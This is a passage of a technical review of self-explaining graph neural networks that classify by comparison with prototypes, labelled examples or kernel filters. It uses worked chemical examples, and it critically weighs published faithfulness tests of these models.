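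For five prototypes per class and δ = 0.5, the required margin is 10 × ln 2.25, or about 8.1. With two classes, this means ProtGNN must already give the correct class a probability of about 0.9997. The margin is largest at this δ and falls towards 6.9 as δ approaches 0 or 1, but even a margin of 6.9 means a probability of 0.999. With a very small δ, the subgraph's embedding can also barely differ from that of the whole graph.

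Suppose a graph is at a squared distance of 0.1 from each of the five prototypes of its own class and 4 from each of the five prototypes of the other class. Its totals for the two classes are 12.0 and 1.1, and the margin of 10.9 is large enough for the theorem to apply. With δ = 0.5, the theorem then requires the subgraph selected for a prototype of the correct class to have an embedding within 0.07 of the whole graph's. In the ethanol example, cutting off one carbon moves the embedding by 1.05. A trained network will have different numbers, but removing a large part of a molecule could easily move the embedding by more than the theorem allows, especially if the backbone adds up the node embeddings.

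The earlier worked example fails to meet the theorem's conditions for a different reason. Its total for class A is ahead by 4.38, which is more than the 3.24 required for two prototypes per class at δ = 0.5. But the graph has a squared distance of 1 from the second class A prototype, and the theorem requires less than 1 for every prototype of the correct class. During training, the cluster cost is low if just one prototype of the correct class is near the graph, while the diversity loss pushes the prototypes apart. For instance, if five prototypes have length 2 and the cosine between any two of them is 0.3, no point lies within a distance of 1 of all five, since even the best-placed point is 1.50 from each.

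Training doesn't enforce the limits on how far *h′* can be from *h*, either. The edge network learns to bring the subgraph's embedding closer to the prototype, even if that moves it away from the embedding of the whole graph. Training can also change the last-layer weights from 1 and 0.

The theorem guarantees that ProtGNN+ keeps ProtGNN's correct answer for graphs that meet all the conditions. It doesn't compare ProtGNN with a black-box GNN, so it cannot show that prototypes do not reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that the similar accuracy of their models and the original GNNs "empirically verifies" the theorem. The theorem also doesn't address faithfulness, because a subgraph could satisfy every condition and still misrepresent what the backbone responds to.

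## How do other graph networks build comparison with examples into classification?

Other graph networks that classify by comparison with examples differ from ProtGNN in what they compare, where the examples come from, or both. These choices determine what a user sees and how much of the prediction that explains.

### Voting by the nearest labelled nodes

*Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai and Wang, 2021) proposes SE-GNN, which uses real examples, the simplest kind to show someone, instead of prototypes. For example, to classify a paper in a citation network, SE-GNN compares it with every labelled paper and takes a weighted vote among the most similar ones.

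The similarity has two halves. One compares the nodes themselves, using embeddings from a small neural network and a single GCN layer. Dai and Wang avoid a deeper GNN because extra layers can make the embeddings of different nodes nearly identical, and because they would mix the surrounding structure into a score that is meant to describe the node. The other half compares the surroundings. Each edge gets an embedding, the average of its two end nodes, and SE-GNN pairs every edge within two steps of the target node with the most similar edge around the labelled node:

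$$s(v_t, v_l) = \lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(h_t, h_l) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\max_j\,\mathrm{sim}(e_t^i, e_l^j)$$

Here $v_t$ is the target node, $v_l$ a labelled node, *h* a node embedding, *e* an edge embedding and *M* the number of edges around the target. In the experiments λ is 0.5. Each voter's weight is proportional to $e^{s}$, where *s* is its score. With three voters, two from class A with scores of 0.75 and 0.65 and one from class B with 0.55, class A gets a probability of 0.70, slightly more than the 0.67 it would get from an unweighted vote.

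The user sees the nearest labelled nodes, the two parts of each score, and the pairs of matched edges. The experiments used the votes of 25, 40 or 50 labelled nodes, so a picture of the nearest two or three leaves out most of the vote. The standard Cora split has only 20 labelled papers per class, so even a perfect ranking would include at least five voters from the wrong class.

The edge matching also goes only from the target node to the labelled node. Suppose the target paper cites three theory papers, and a labelled paper cites one very similar theory paper and ten papers on other subjects. All three target edges can pair with the same edge, so the structural score is close to its maximum and the ten other citations don't affect it.

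Class labels don't identify matching edges, so SE-GNN also trains on two altered copies of the graph, with 20% of the features masked or 10% of the edges replaced. It learns to give the same node or edge similar embeddings in both copies. To check the matching, Dai and Wang built a graph from pieces of Cora and noisy copies of those pieces, so they knew the correct partner of each edge. SE-GNN matched 81% of edges correctly, compared with 25% when matching used the embeddings of an ordinary GCN. The similarity between the noisy copies and the alterations used in training may have helped SE-GNN.

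### Prototypes for single nodes

*Prototype-Based Interpretable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2024) also uses a small set of learned prototypes but compares them with individual node embeddings. Its design, PIGNN, is closer to the image classifier ProtoPNet than ProtGNN is, with nodes in place of image regions. To classify a graph, PIGNN takes each prototype's highest similarity to any node and passes these scores to a final layer. To classify a node, it uses only that node's similarities to the prototypes.

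This makes it much easier to find a real example for a prototype. MUTAG contains 3,371 atoms, so a computer can compare a prototype with every one, whereas ProtGNN needs a tree search over subgraphs. The atoms' embeddings also come from intact molecules, so the network never processes a fragment.

The drawing is coarser, however. Ragno and colleagues highlight everything within three steps of the best-matching node, because their networks have three layers. In the benzene ring with a nitro group opposite a chlorine, the neighbourhood of the nitrogen covers eight of the ten heavy atoms, leaving out only the chlorine and the carbon it is attached to. Some of the eight may have had no influence, since the highlight shows only where the information could have come from. The method also uses only the highest similarity, so a molecule with three matching groups may score no higher than a molecule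 with one.

Ragno and colleagues built two versions. One uses ProtoPNet's distance-based similarity. The other follows TesNet, a later image classifier that scores by the cosine of the angle between an embedding and a prototype and penalises prototypes of the same class unless they are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and they are all at right angles:

$$\mathrm{Orth} = \sum_{k}\lVert P_k P_k^{\top} - I\rVert_F^2$$

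The rows of $P_k$ are the prototypes of class *k*, so $P_kP_k^{\top}$ holds the inner product of every pair. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between this matrix and the identity matrix *I*. It is 82 for the prototypes (1, 0) and (3, 0), and 1.96 for (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), which ProtGNN's diversity loss does not penalise. The TesNet version thus avoids ProtGNN's mismatch between a loss based on angles and a score based on distances. A further term pushes the prototypes of different classes apart.

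Drawing the prototypes sometimes showed that a model had learned an unintended rule. On BA-2Motifs, one model's prototypes for the first class all matched the planted house, but those for the second class matched a three-node pattern instead of the planted five-node ring. More than 86% of the graphs in the second class had an activation above 0.95 for these prototypes, and Ragno and colleagues suspect an artefact of how the data set was generated. In another data set, the model classified a tree node as "grid". The node's many neighbours gave it a similarity of 0.7 to a grid prototype.

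### Generating the prototypes

A subgraph cut from one training graph may not be typical of its class. PxGNN, which Dai and Wang (2022) introduced in *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, therefore generates its prototype graphs. Each prototype is a set of learnable embeddings, one per node. A small neural network turns each embedding into node features $\tilde x_i$, and a second formula gives the weight of a possible edge between two nodes:

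$$\tilde S_{ij} = \sigma\big(W \cdot [\tilde x_i;\, \tilde x_j]\big)$$

PxGNN trains its generator to reconstruct training graphs from their embeddings so that it learns what realistic graphs look like. Each prototype also starts from a real graph. PxGNN clusters the embeddings of the graphs predicted to be in each class and picks the graph nearest to each cluster's centre. A penalty then discourages the prototype from moving far from its starting point. The prototype keeps an edge of the starting graph if the edge's weight is above 0.2, but adds a new edge only if its weight is above 0.8.

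The starting graph may affect the final structure more than the generator does. The edge formula uses only the features of the two nodes, so six carbons with identical features in a benzene ring would give all 15 carbon pairs the same weight. If that weight were 0.5, the two thresholds would keep the six bonds of the starting ring and reject the other nine pairs. Generated features can differ a little from atom to atom, so the generator can still change the structure somewhat.

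To classify a graph, PxGNN embeds it and the prototype graphs with a two-layer GCN, and the nearest prototypes vote with weights of the same form as in SE-GNN. The number of voters is the number of prototypes per class, between two and six. If all the voters belong to one class, that class gets a probability of exactly 1, however far they are from the input. The user sees the most similar prototype graph of the predicted class. PxGNN can also classify a node by treating its neighbourhood as the input graph.

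PxGNN needs no projection because it embeds the same graph it draws, so its prototypes can't drift from their drawings as ProtGNN's can between projections. But surviving edges keep their fractional weights, which a plain drawing hides. The training objective also doesn't require generated molecules to be chemically possible, though Dai and Wang suggest that users could add rules for this.

Dai and Wang tested the prototypes by running a separately trained GCN on them. On MUTAG, the GCN's average confidence was 94.5% for PxGNN's prototypes and 55.9% for ProtGNN's. Some of this gap could come from how the GCN handles unfamiliar inputs, because PxGNN's prototypes start from complete graphs while ProtGNN's are fragments. Dai and Wang also tuned PxGNN's settings partly on prototype quality.

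### Selecting a subgraph before comparing

Seo, Kim and Park (*Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck*, 2023) observed that ProtGNN's prototypes for mutagenic molecules often contained many rings and no nitro group. They attribute this to the comparison of whole graphs. Their model, PGIB, first reduces the input to a key subgraph and compares only that subgraph with the prototypes.

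A GIN computes an embedding $h_i$ for each node, and a small network turns it into a probability $p_i$ of keeping the node. PGIB then replaces some embeddings with noise:

$$z_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon, \qquad \lambda_i \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_i), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal N(\mu_h, \sigma_h^2)$$

Each node keeps its embedding (λ = 1) with probability $p_i$. Otherwise (λ = 0), the embedding is replaced with random numbers that have the same mean and spread as the node embeddings. The loss is designed to discard as much of the graph as the prediction allows, which is the information bottleneck in the paper's title, and another term encourages neighbouring nodes to be kept or discarded together. PGIB pools the result and compares it with seven prototypes per class, using ProtGNN's similarity formula. It uses one subgraph for all the prototypes, whereas ProtGNN+ selects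 a different subgraph for each.

The seven prototypes for each class can include duplicates. Starting at epoch 100, PGIB merges the 30% most similar pairs every 50 epochs. Two prototypes are similar if they give the training subgraphs similar scores. For example, if one scores three subgraphs at 4.6, 0.7 and 2.4 and another scores them at 4.4, 0.8 and 2.5, the squared differences add up to only 0.06, so the pair is a good candidate for merging. PGIB deletes one prototype and adds its weights to the other's, which hardly changes the class totals. This method catches duplicates that ProtGNN's diversity loss misses, because it compares the prototypes' effects on the score.

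PGIB draws its prototypes as ProtGNN does, so the user sees training subgraphs along with the nodes kept from the input. However, the embeddings of the two are calculated slightly differently. The GIN processes the whole input before PGIB discards any nodes, so a kept atom's embedding still includes information from discarded neighbours, while the subgraph behind a prototype goes through the GIN alone. With the two-layer GCN used earlier for ethanol, the carbon–oxygen pair has a pooled embedding of (1.29, 0.76) inside the molecule and (1, 1) on its own. Ignoring the noise that replaces the end carbon, the similarity between these two embeddings is 2.07, whereas an exact match would score 9.21.

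PGIB's final layer receives the subgraph's embedding as well as the similarity scores, so the prototype scores alone don't fully explain a prediction. Suppose the prototypes add 1.0 to the total for class A and 1.5 to the total for class B, while the embedding directly adds 2.0 to A. The model then predicts A with a probability of 0.82, although the prototypes contribute more to B.

### Graph kernel networks: counting shared walks

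All the prototype designs above compare embeddings, whose individual numbers a chemist can't interpret. Graph kernel networks compare graphs directly, using a graph kernel, which is a function that scores how similar two graphs are. *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks* (Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis, 2020) introduced a network, usually called RWNN or RWGNN, whose first layer consists of small trainable "hidden graphs", or filters. The network compares each input graph with these filters and passes the resulting scores to an ordinary neural network.

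The usual kernel counts the walks that two graphs have in common. It uses the product graph, which has one node for every pair made of a node from one graph and a node from the other. Two pairs share an edge if their members are joined in both graphs, so one walk on the product graph corresponds to simultaneous walks on the two originals. The kernel for walks of up to *P* steps is

$$K(G, G') = \sum_{p=0}^{P} s^{\top} A_\times^{\,p}\, s$$

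where $A_\times$ is the adjacency table of the product graph, with a 1 for each edge, and *s* lists how similar the two members of each pair are.

Take ethanol as the input and a filter of one carbon joined to one oxygen. The similarity is 1 if the elements match and 0 if they don't. Ethanol's three atoms and the filter's two give six pairs, of which three match: each of ethanol's carbons with the filter's carbon, and the two oxygens. These are the walks of length 0. For length 1, the only edge between matching pairs is the carbon–oxygen bond, which counts once in each direction. For length 2, there are four walks that start and end at a matching pair. Here are the same counts for propane, which has three carbons in a row and no oxygen:

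| Input | Length 0 | Length 1 | Length 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethanol | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Propane | 3 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Propane gets the same total as ethanol for a filter that contains an oxygen. The formula checks the elements only at the start and end of a walk, so it counts propane's six walks of length 2 as matches even though they step from carbon to carbon and the filter steps from carbon to oxygen and back. If every step had to match, ethanol would score 7 and propane 3. Counting each length separately would also distinguish the two. *TGNN* (2023) counts only walks of one fixed length, but it does this to simplify the calculation. *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel* (2024) discusses problems with how these networks use the kernel and proposes a "color-matching" version. *Geometric Random Walk Graph Neural Networks via Implicit Layers*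 extends the count to walks of infinite length.

RWGNN compares each filter with the entire input, while the later KerGNN compares it with the neighbourhood of every node, which shows where in the graph the filter responds. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) explain in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* that both models learn their filters by gradient descent, as tables of continuous values for edges and features. A user can therefore look at a filter without projection, but has to interpret fractional bonds and atoms that are partly carbon and partly oxygen.

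The model in *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021) avoids this by keeping its filters discrete, but this means learning them by randomised search instead of gradient descent. Below each filter, the paper shows the training graph with the strongest response and colours its nodes by how strongly they respond. To find which filters matter, the paper sets one filter's response to zero at a time and measures the classification loss again.

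### Comparing with many real subgraphs

The most recent design here, GraphOracle, drops learned prototypes again. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* describes how it collects subgraphs from the training graphs with short random walks that start at the best-connected nodes. A GIN embeds the input and all of the collected subgraphs, and the similarity between an input *G* and a subgraph *S* is

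$$\psi(G, S) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_G - z_S\rVert^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

where *z* is an embedding and θ is a setting that controls how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Fully connected layers convert the list of similarities into class scores. An extra loss term pushes the model to assign each subgraph clearly to one class when it classifies the subgraph as an input. For each class, the user sees the subgraphs with the largest weights in the last layer.

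A small subgraph can have a low similarity to a molecule that contains it, because the formula compares it with the whole molecule. With the ethanol embeddings and θ = 1, the similarity is 0.58 for the carbon–oxygen pair and 0.65 for the pair of carbons, although ethanol contains both. If the classifier has one fully connected layer, each weight belongs to one subgraph. With more layers, the last one receives mixtures of all the similarities, so a large weight there no longer corresponds to a single subgraph.

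### The designs side by side

| Design | What it compares | Where the examples come from | What the user sees | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtGNN | whole graph (ProtGNN+: selected parts) | learned, then replaced by a training subgraph | training subgraphs and scores | graphs, nodes |
| SE-GNN | node and its two-step neighbourhood | labelled nodes | nearest labelled nodes and matched edges | nodes |
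| PIGNN | single node embeddings | learned, then replaced by a training node's embedding | neighbourhood of the best-matching node | graphs, nodes |
| PxGNN | whole graph or node's neighbourhood | generated from learned embeddings | generated graph | graphs, nodes |
| PGIB | one selected subgraph | learned, then replaced by a training subgraph | training subgraphs and kept nodes | graphs |
| RWGNN | whole graph | learned as small graphs | the filters | graphs |
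| KerGNN | neighbourhood of each node | learned as small graphs | the filters and each node's response | graphs |
| GraphOracle | whole graph | training subgraphs from random walks | subgraphs with the largest weights per class | graphs |

Proszewska and Siddharth describe prototype and kernel networks with the same three steps: compute similarities, combine them over the graph, and predict from the result. The two families differ more in the last step than is apparent from the table. A prototype belongs to one class from the start, so a user can read a close match as evidence for that class, subject to the learned weights. A kernel filter isn't assigned to a class, so the neural network that follows can treat a strong response as evidence for "mutagenic" in one molecule and for "harmless" in another, depending on how the other filters respond.

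## Do prototype explanations show what drove the prediction?

Zhang and colleagues call ProtGNN's explanations "always faithful", meaning that the model computes them while it classifies. This is true of one part of the explanation, the weighted sum of similarity scores that produces the class probabilities.

A chemist, however, mostly looks at the drawings. One shows a training subgraph in place of each prototype, and ProtGNN+ adds another showing the part of the input that matched the prototype. The sum uses neither drawing. Christiansen and colleagues make this distinction for prototype networks in general. The explanation is faithful to the prototypes by construction, but turning prototypes into nodes and edges is usually inexact, so the drawn subgraph is not guaranteed to show what drove the prediction.

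### From a list of numbers to a drawing

ProtGNN's prototypes can move after their last projection, and even a small movement matters because the similarity score changes fastest when the distance is close to zero. In the ethanol example, projection placed a prototype at (1, 1), exactly on the carbon–oxygen pair, giving the pair a similarity score of 9.21. If later training moves the prototype to (1.1, 0.9), the score drops to 3.93, but the explanation would still show the same drawing. Zhang and colleagues do not report how far their final prototypes were from the subgraphs they drew.

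With the original settings, projection starts at epoch 150, and some training runs may end before then. The prototypes in such a run would be lists of numbers that don't correspond to any real subgraph. The GraphOracle experiments in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* started projection at epoch 50 to guarantee at least one projection on every data set, which suggests that training sometimes ended before epoch 150.

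Freezing the prototypes after a final projection, as ProtoPNet does, would fix both problems, but a single drawing would still represent a whole region of embeddings. Because the plain GCN ignores bond type, for example, a prototype drawn as a carbon with a single bond to oxygen matches one with a double bond just as well, although chemists treat the two groups as very different.

One remedy comes from image classification, where ProtoConcept shows all the image patches within some radius of a prototype instead of only the nearest (*This Looks Better than That*, 2024). Around the ethanol prototype's position before projection, (1.2, 0.9), a squared radius of 1 would include the carbon–oxygen pair, the whole molecule and a single carbon atom. A user who saw all three would realise that the prototype doesn't stand for one chemical group.

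### Explanations against random subgraphs

Christiansen and colleagues tested whether the drawn subgraphs are faithful. They compared ProtGNN, two versions of PIGNN (P with ProtoPNet's similarity, T with TesNet's), and GISST, which has no prototypes and learns how important each edge and feature is. They put the original implementations into one framework and trained each model five times on four data sets, splitting the graphs 80/10/10 into training, validation and test sets.

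For each explanation, they also drew a random subgraph of the same size from the same graph and scored it the same way. Without this control, a Fid⁻ of 0.14 is hard to interpret, because a network that barely reacts to missing atoms would give a low Fid⁻ for any subgraph. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the model's explanation and the second is for the random subgraph.

| Data set | Model | Accuracy | Unf (low is good) | Fid⁻ (low is good) | Fid⁺ (high is good) |
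|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBBP | GISST | 0.87 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.21 | 0.16 / 0.20 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+P | 0.86 | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.33 / 0.22 |
| BBBP | PIGNN+T | 0.86 | 0.10 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.27 |
| BBBP | ProtGNN | 0.85 | 0.15 / 0.27 | 0.14 / 0.23 | 0.21 / 0.20 |
| MUTAG | GISST | 0.86 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.50 / 0.38 |
| MUTAG | PIGNN+P | 0.82 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.26 / 0.59 | 0.42 / 0.52 |
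| MUTAG | PIGNN+T | 0.84 | 0.14 / 0.08 | 0.40 / 0.51 | 0.37 / 0.40 |
| MUTAG | ProtGNN | 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.10 / 0.18 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| BA-2Motifs | GISST | 0.98 | 0.13 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.52 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+P | 1.00 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.01 / 0.50 |
| BA-2Motifs | PIGNN+T | 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.21 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.56 |
| BA-2Motifs | ProtGNN | 0.51 | not scored | not scored | not scored |
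| BAMultiShapes | GISST | 0.79 | 0.11 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.42 / 0.39 |
| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+P | 0.96 | 0.32 / 0.32 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.54 / 0.54 |
| BAMultiShapes | PIGNN+T | 0.92 | 0.13 / 0.30 | 0.46 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| BAMultiShapes | ProtGNN | 0.64 | not scored | not scored | not scored |

The explanations beat the random subgraphs in 20 of the 28 comparisons on the two sufficiency scores, Unf and Fid⁻, but in only 7 of 14 on the necessity score, Fid⁺. They therefore do better on sufficiency than on necessity. The paper states the opposite in one sentence, but that contradicts its definitions of the scores.

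On the two molecular data sets, MUTAG and BBBP, ProtGNN's explanations beat random ones on every score except Unf on MUTAG, where the two tie. The margins vary, though. A BBBP test set has about 204 molecules, so a Fid⁻ of 0.14 means that keeping only the highlighted part changes the prediction for about 29 of them. Deleting the highlighted part changes the prediction for about 43, and deleting a random part of the same size changes it for about 41, so the highlighted part is hardly more necessary than a random one.

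ProtGNN's perfect Unf of 0.00 on MUTAG also means little, since random subgraphs get the same score. Yet its explanations changed the predicted class for 10% of the molecules. Christiansen and colleagues explain that the overall distribution of probabilities stayed stable despite these changes. A score of 0.00 implies that the changed predictions were never confident, because if a tenth of the molecules had dropped from a probability of 0.90 to 0.49, the average Unf would have been at least 0.03.

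ProtGNN failed to learn the task on the synthetic datasets when Christiansen and colleagues trained it. Its accuracy on BA-2Motifs was 0.51, which is chance level for two equally common classes, and it tended to give most graphs the same label. Christiansen and colleagues did not score its explanations on these datasets, because the scores are unreliable when a model hardly changes its answer. Proszewska and Siddharth trained ProtGNN successfully on the same data, reporting 100% accuracy on BA-2Motifs and 85% on BAMultiShapes. They gave it no node features on these datasets and tuned it for accuracy, while Christiansen and colleagues supplied counts of edges and triangles. Either difference might explain the gap in accuracy.

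PIGNN+P on BA-2Motifs is the most striking failure in the table. The model classifies every graph correctly, but keeping only the explanation changes the prediction 59% of the time, and deleting the explanation changes it 1% of the time. Deleting a random subgraph of the same size changes it half the time. The network evidently relied on the rest of the graph and did not need the subgraph shown as the explanation. One cause may be that PIGNN keeps only each prototype's highest similarity to any node. When several nodes match a prototype almost equally well, deleting the best match barely changes the score. That would explain the low Fid⁺, but not why the explanation fails on its own.

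In these rows, the random control scores exactly 0.50 on both Fid⁻ and Fid⁺, with no variation between runs. This would happen if the network put every fragment into one class, so that half the graphs changed label and half did not. On BAMultiShapes, all four of PIGNN+P's scores are 0.54, again without variation, which could have the same cause. If so, these scores describe how the network treats fragments in general and carry no information about the explanation.

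The results also vary between runs. PIGNN+T's Fid⁻ on MUTAG is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so its lead over the random baseline's 0.51 could easily be due to chance. Christiansen and colleagues describe the work as preliminary, and it covers only whole-graph classification. Their finding that no model was consistently faithful across the four data sets is well supported, since PIGNN+P's Fid⁻ ranges from 0.07 to 0.59.

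### Removing prototypes instead of atoms

All of these tests cut up the graph, so they combine errors in the drawing with the network's reactions to strange inputs. The GraphOracle experiments avoid both by leaving the graph whole and deleting entries from the list of similarity scores. They pick the prototypes whose weights differ most between classes and calculate the probability of the true class without those prototypes, and then with only those prototypes. The reported score is the difference between two fidelities:

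$$\mathrm{Fid}_\Delta = \mathrm{Fid}^+ - \mathrm{Fid}^- = \operatorname{mean}\big[\,p(\text{chosen only}) - p(\text{the others only})\,\big]$$

The original probability appears in both fidelities and cancels out. A positive score means the chosen prototypes predict the true class better than the rest.

On MUTAG, ProtGNN scored 0.5 percentage points when half of its prototypes were chosen for the test, so that half was about as informative as the other half. It scored −3.6 when a quarter were chosen. PGIB, which selects a subgraph before comparing it with prototypes, scored about −22 with half of them, so its supposedly most important prototypes were much worse than the rest. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* concludes that neither model explains its classes faithfully.

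That conclusion applies to the learned weights as a description of a whole class. The explanation of a single prediction also includes that graph's similarity scores, and a prototype with a large weight adds nothing if the graph is far from it. Duplicate prototypes could also produce a score near zero. For example, a graph may be very close to two prototypes of its own class, each adding 4.61, while the other class has a total of 0.92. Deleting one prototype lowers the probability only from above 0.99 to 0.98, because either one is enough by itself. The sum is right in that case, but a user who reads one prototype as the reason for the prediction is mistaken.

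The test favours GraphOracle, which was designed to have weights that separate the classes, and it uses only about 19 molecules from MUTAG. The near-zero score for ProtGNN is therefore weak evidence against it, and the large negative score for PGIB is slightly stronger evidence against PGIB.

The same experiments also included drawings of the top prototype of each class. ProtGNN's prototype for the mutagenic class contained no nitro group, as Seo and colleagues had observed, but Zhang and colleagues' own figure shows nitro groups among the mutagenic prototypes. PGIB's nitro group appeared in the prototype for the harmless class. On BA-2Motifs, ProtGNN's prototypes included the house and some irrelevant nodes but not the ring, while PGIB's included only the ring. These drawings are evidence about plausibility. A nitro prototype for the harmless class isn't necessarily a mistake if the harmless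 MUTAG compounds also contain nitro groups, as the description of the data set implies.

### Ten measures on five kinds of network

Proszewska and Siddharth's framework, AIM, is designed to compare explanations across models. The usual probability drops are hard to compare because each network has its own scale, so AIM uses ten measures based on changes in the predicted class and on the overlap between subgraphs (the number of shared nodes divided by the number of nodes in either subgraph).

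| Measure | How it works |
|---|---|
| A1, accuracy of single explanations | overlap between the explanation and the known one |
| A2, accuracy of prototypes or filters | number of edits that would turn the closest one into the known pattern, scaled |
| I1, sufficiency | share of sampled graphs that keep their class, when each contains the explanation and about half of the other nodes |
| I2, necessity | share of sampled graphs that change class, when each contains about half of the other nodes and none of the explanation |
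| I3 and I4, robustness | overlap between explanations before and after random changes to about 10% of the features or edges outside the explanation, when the class stays the same |
| I5, consistency | overlap between repeated explanations of the same graph |
| M1 and M2, correctness | how much the explanation changes after random changes to the features or edges of the prototypes or filters |
| M3, redundancy | correlation between the responses of different prototypes or filters |

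Proszewska and Siddharth report every measure so that higher is better. M1 and M2 most directly test whether prototype explanations show what drove the prediction. If the prototypes determine which part of the graph the explanation highlights, scrambling them should change which part is highlighted.

They compared ProtGNN with two graph kernel networks, KerGNN and GKNN (the design from *Graph Kernel Neural Networks*), and with an ordinary GIN and GAT. For models that don't highlight nodes themselves, they used separate explainers, and also wrote their own, SHAPExplainer. It gives each filter a Shapley value for its contribution to the prediction, then divides this value among the nodes in proportion to their responses to that filter. If a filter has a value of 0.6 and three nodes respond to it with 2, 1 and 1, the nodes get 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15.

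Proszewska and Siddharth explained ProtGNN with Shapley value sampling, a general post-hoc method, because SHAPExplainer was too slow. Their ProtGNN highlights are therefore post-hoc explanations of a self-explaining model, and ProtGNN's scores on the instance-level measures don't directly assess the subgraphs that ProtGNN+ would select. The choice of explainer also affected the scores. On MUTAG, the highlights overlapped the known explanation by 0.76 with GNNExplainer and 0.65 with Shapley value sampling.

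ProtGNN did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity. It did worse on robustness, which Proszewska and Siddharth attribute to how it samples subgraphs. Consistency was low for all the interpretable models, especially on real data. On M1 and M2, changing the prototypes or filters made little difference to the highlighted nodes, and M3 showed that many of the learned patterns responded to the same graphs. Proszewska and Siddharth suggest that the models may not use their learned patterns as effectively as intended.

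The M1 and M2 results are a less serious problem for prototype networks because the highlights come from Shapley value sampling, which measures how much each node affects the output, rather than from the prototypes. An atom that contributes a lot to the graph embedding can affect the output whatever the prototypes are. A prediction could change class while the same atoms stay highlighted, and M1 and M2 would show no change.

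The size of an explanation also affects its scores. Two explanations that each cover 80% of a graph must overlap by at least 0.6, however different the reasons behind them. Proszewska and Siddharth leave sparsity out of AIM because a short explanation can omit something important, but this means an explanation covering the entire graph would score perfectly on sufficiency, robustness and consistency. They also chose the cut-off for each experiment to maximise A1, or the sum of I1 and I2 where no known explanation exists, so the reported values for those measures are the best available rather than typical.

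### Redesigning a kernel network

Proszewska and Siddharth then used the results to modify KerGNN. Their new model, XGKN, makes three changes. When it compares a node's neighbourhood with a filter, it counts only the shared walks that begin at that node, so the response says something about the node itself. It rescales node features to the same length, which makes responses to different filters comparable. And it replaces the sum of the responses with their negative entropy:

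$$z_i = \sum_{v} r_{vi}\,\ln r_{vi}$$

Here $r_{vi}$ is node *v*'s normalised response to filter *i*. If a filter's responses add up to 1 across the nodes, the result is 0 when one node has the whole response and −1.39 when four nodes share it equally. The network can therefore detect whether a filter matches a few specific nodes or the graph in general, which should help separate relevant nodes from irrelevant ones.

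XGKN passes these values to a classifier with a single layer, which makes it easier to see which class each filter supports.

The following table gives the overlap between each model's explanations and the known explanation (A1). The explanations come from Integrated Gradients for GIN and GAT, Shapley value sampling for ProtGNN, and SHAPExplainer for the kernel networks.

| Model | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG |
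|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| GAT | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| GKNN | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| XGKN | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.80 |

XGKN clearly improves on KerGNN. Its filters are also closer to the known patterns, with A2 scores of 0.77, 0.78 and 0.81 on the three data sets against KerGNN's 0.68, 0.72 and 0.80. Proszewska and Siddharth report gains on most of the other measures. But a plain GIN with Integrated Gradients does as well as XGKN on two of the three data sets, and ProtGNN does worse than the GIN on those two. Proszewska and Siddharth acknowledge that adding interpretable components does not guarantee good explanations.

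XGKN's lead on BAMultiShapes depends on the cut-off. Raising the cut-off by one step lowers its score from 0.31 to 0.20. Proszewska and Siddharth found no statistically significant difference between cut-offs, but this drop is about three standard errors in their results, which are averaged over ten data splits. They also designed XGKN to do better on AIM and then tested it with the same measures and data sets, so it still needs a test on data not used to design it.

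A1 and A2 also have the same weakness as other planted answer keys. A network can classify BA-2Motifs by the average number of neighbours, even without node features.

### Whether a person would see the same likeness

The phrase "this molecule resembles that case" invites a chemist to compare the two drawings. The model compares embeddings, and what is close in an embedding need not look alike. The untrained GCN from the first section already shows this when ethanol is compared with three other structures using ProtGNN's formula:

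| Compared with ethanol | Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|---|
| acetaldehyde (double bond to oxygen) | 0 | 9.21 |
| dimethyl ether (oxygen between the two carbons) | 0.08 | 2.59 |
| ethanol's own carbon–oxygen pair | 1.11 | 0.64 |

A chemist puts ethanol, acetaldehyde and dimethyl ether in three different families, and would expect ethanol to match one of its own fragments. Here the fragment has the lowest score because summing the node embeddings makes the score depend heavily on graph size. Training changes these scores and can teach a network to separate such compounds, but only as far as the labels require.

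A score doesn't show which features match, either. ProtoPNet's 6.499 for the head of a woodpecker could reflect its colour, its shape or the background around it. For molecules, it takes little computation to find out by changing one atom and computing the score again. With the prototype at (1, 1), ethanol scores 0.64. Replacing its oxygen with carbon gives propane, which scores 0.19, so the oxygen contributes to the match. Deleting ethanol's end carbon raises the score to 9.21, so that carbon was lowering it. An explanation could list these changes next to the drawing.

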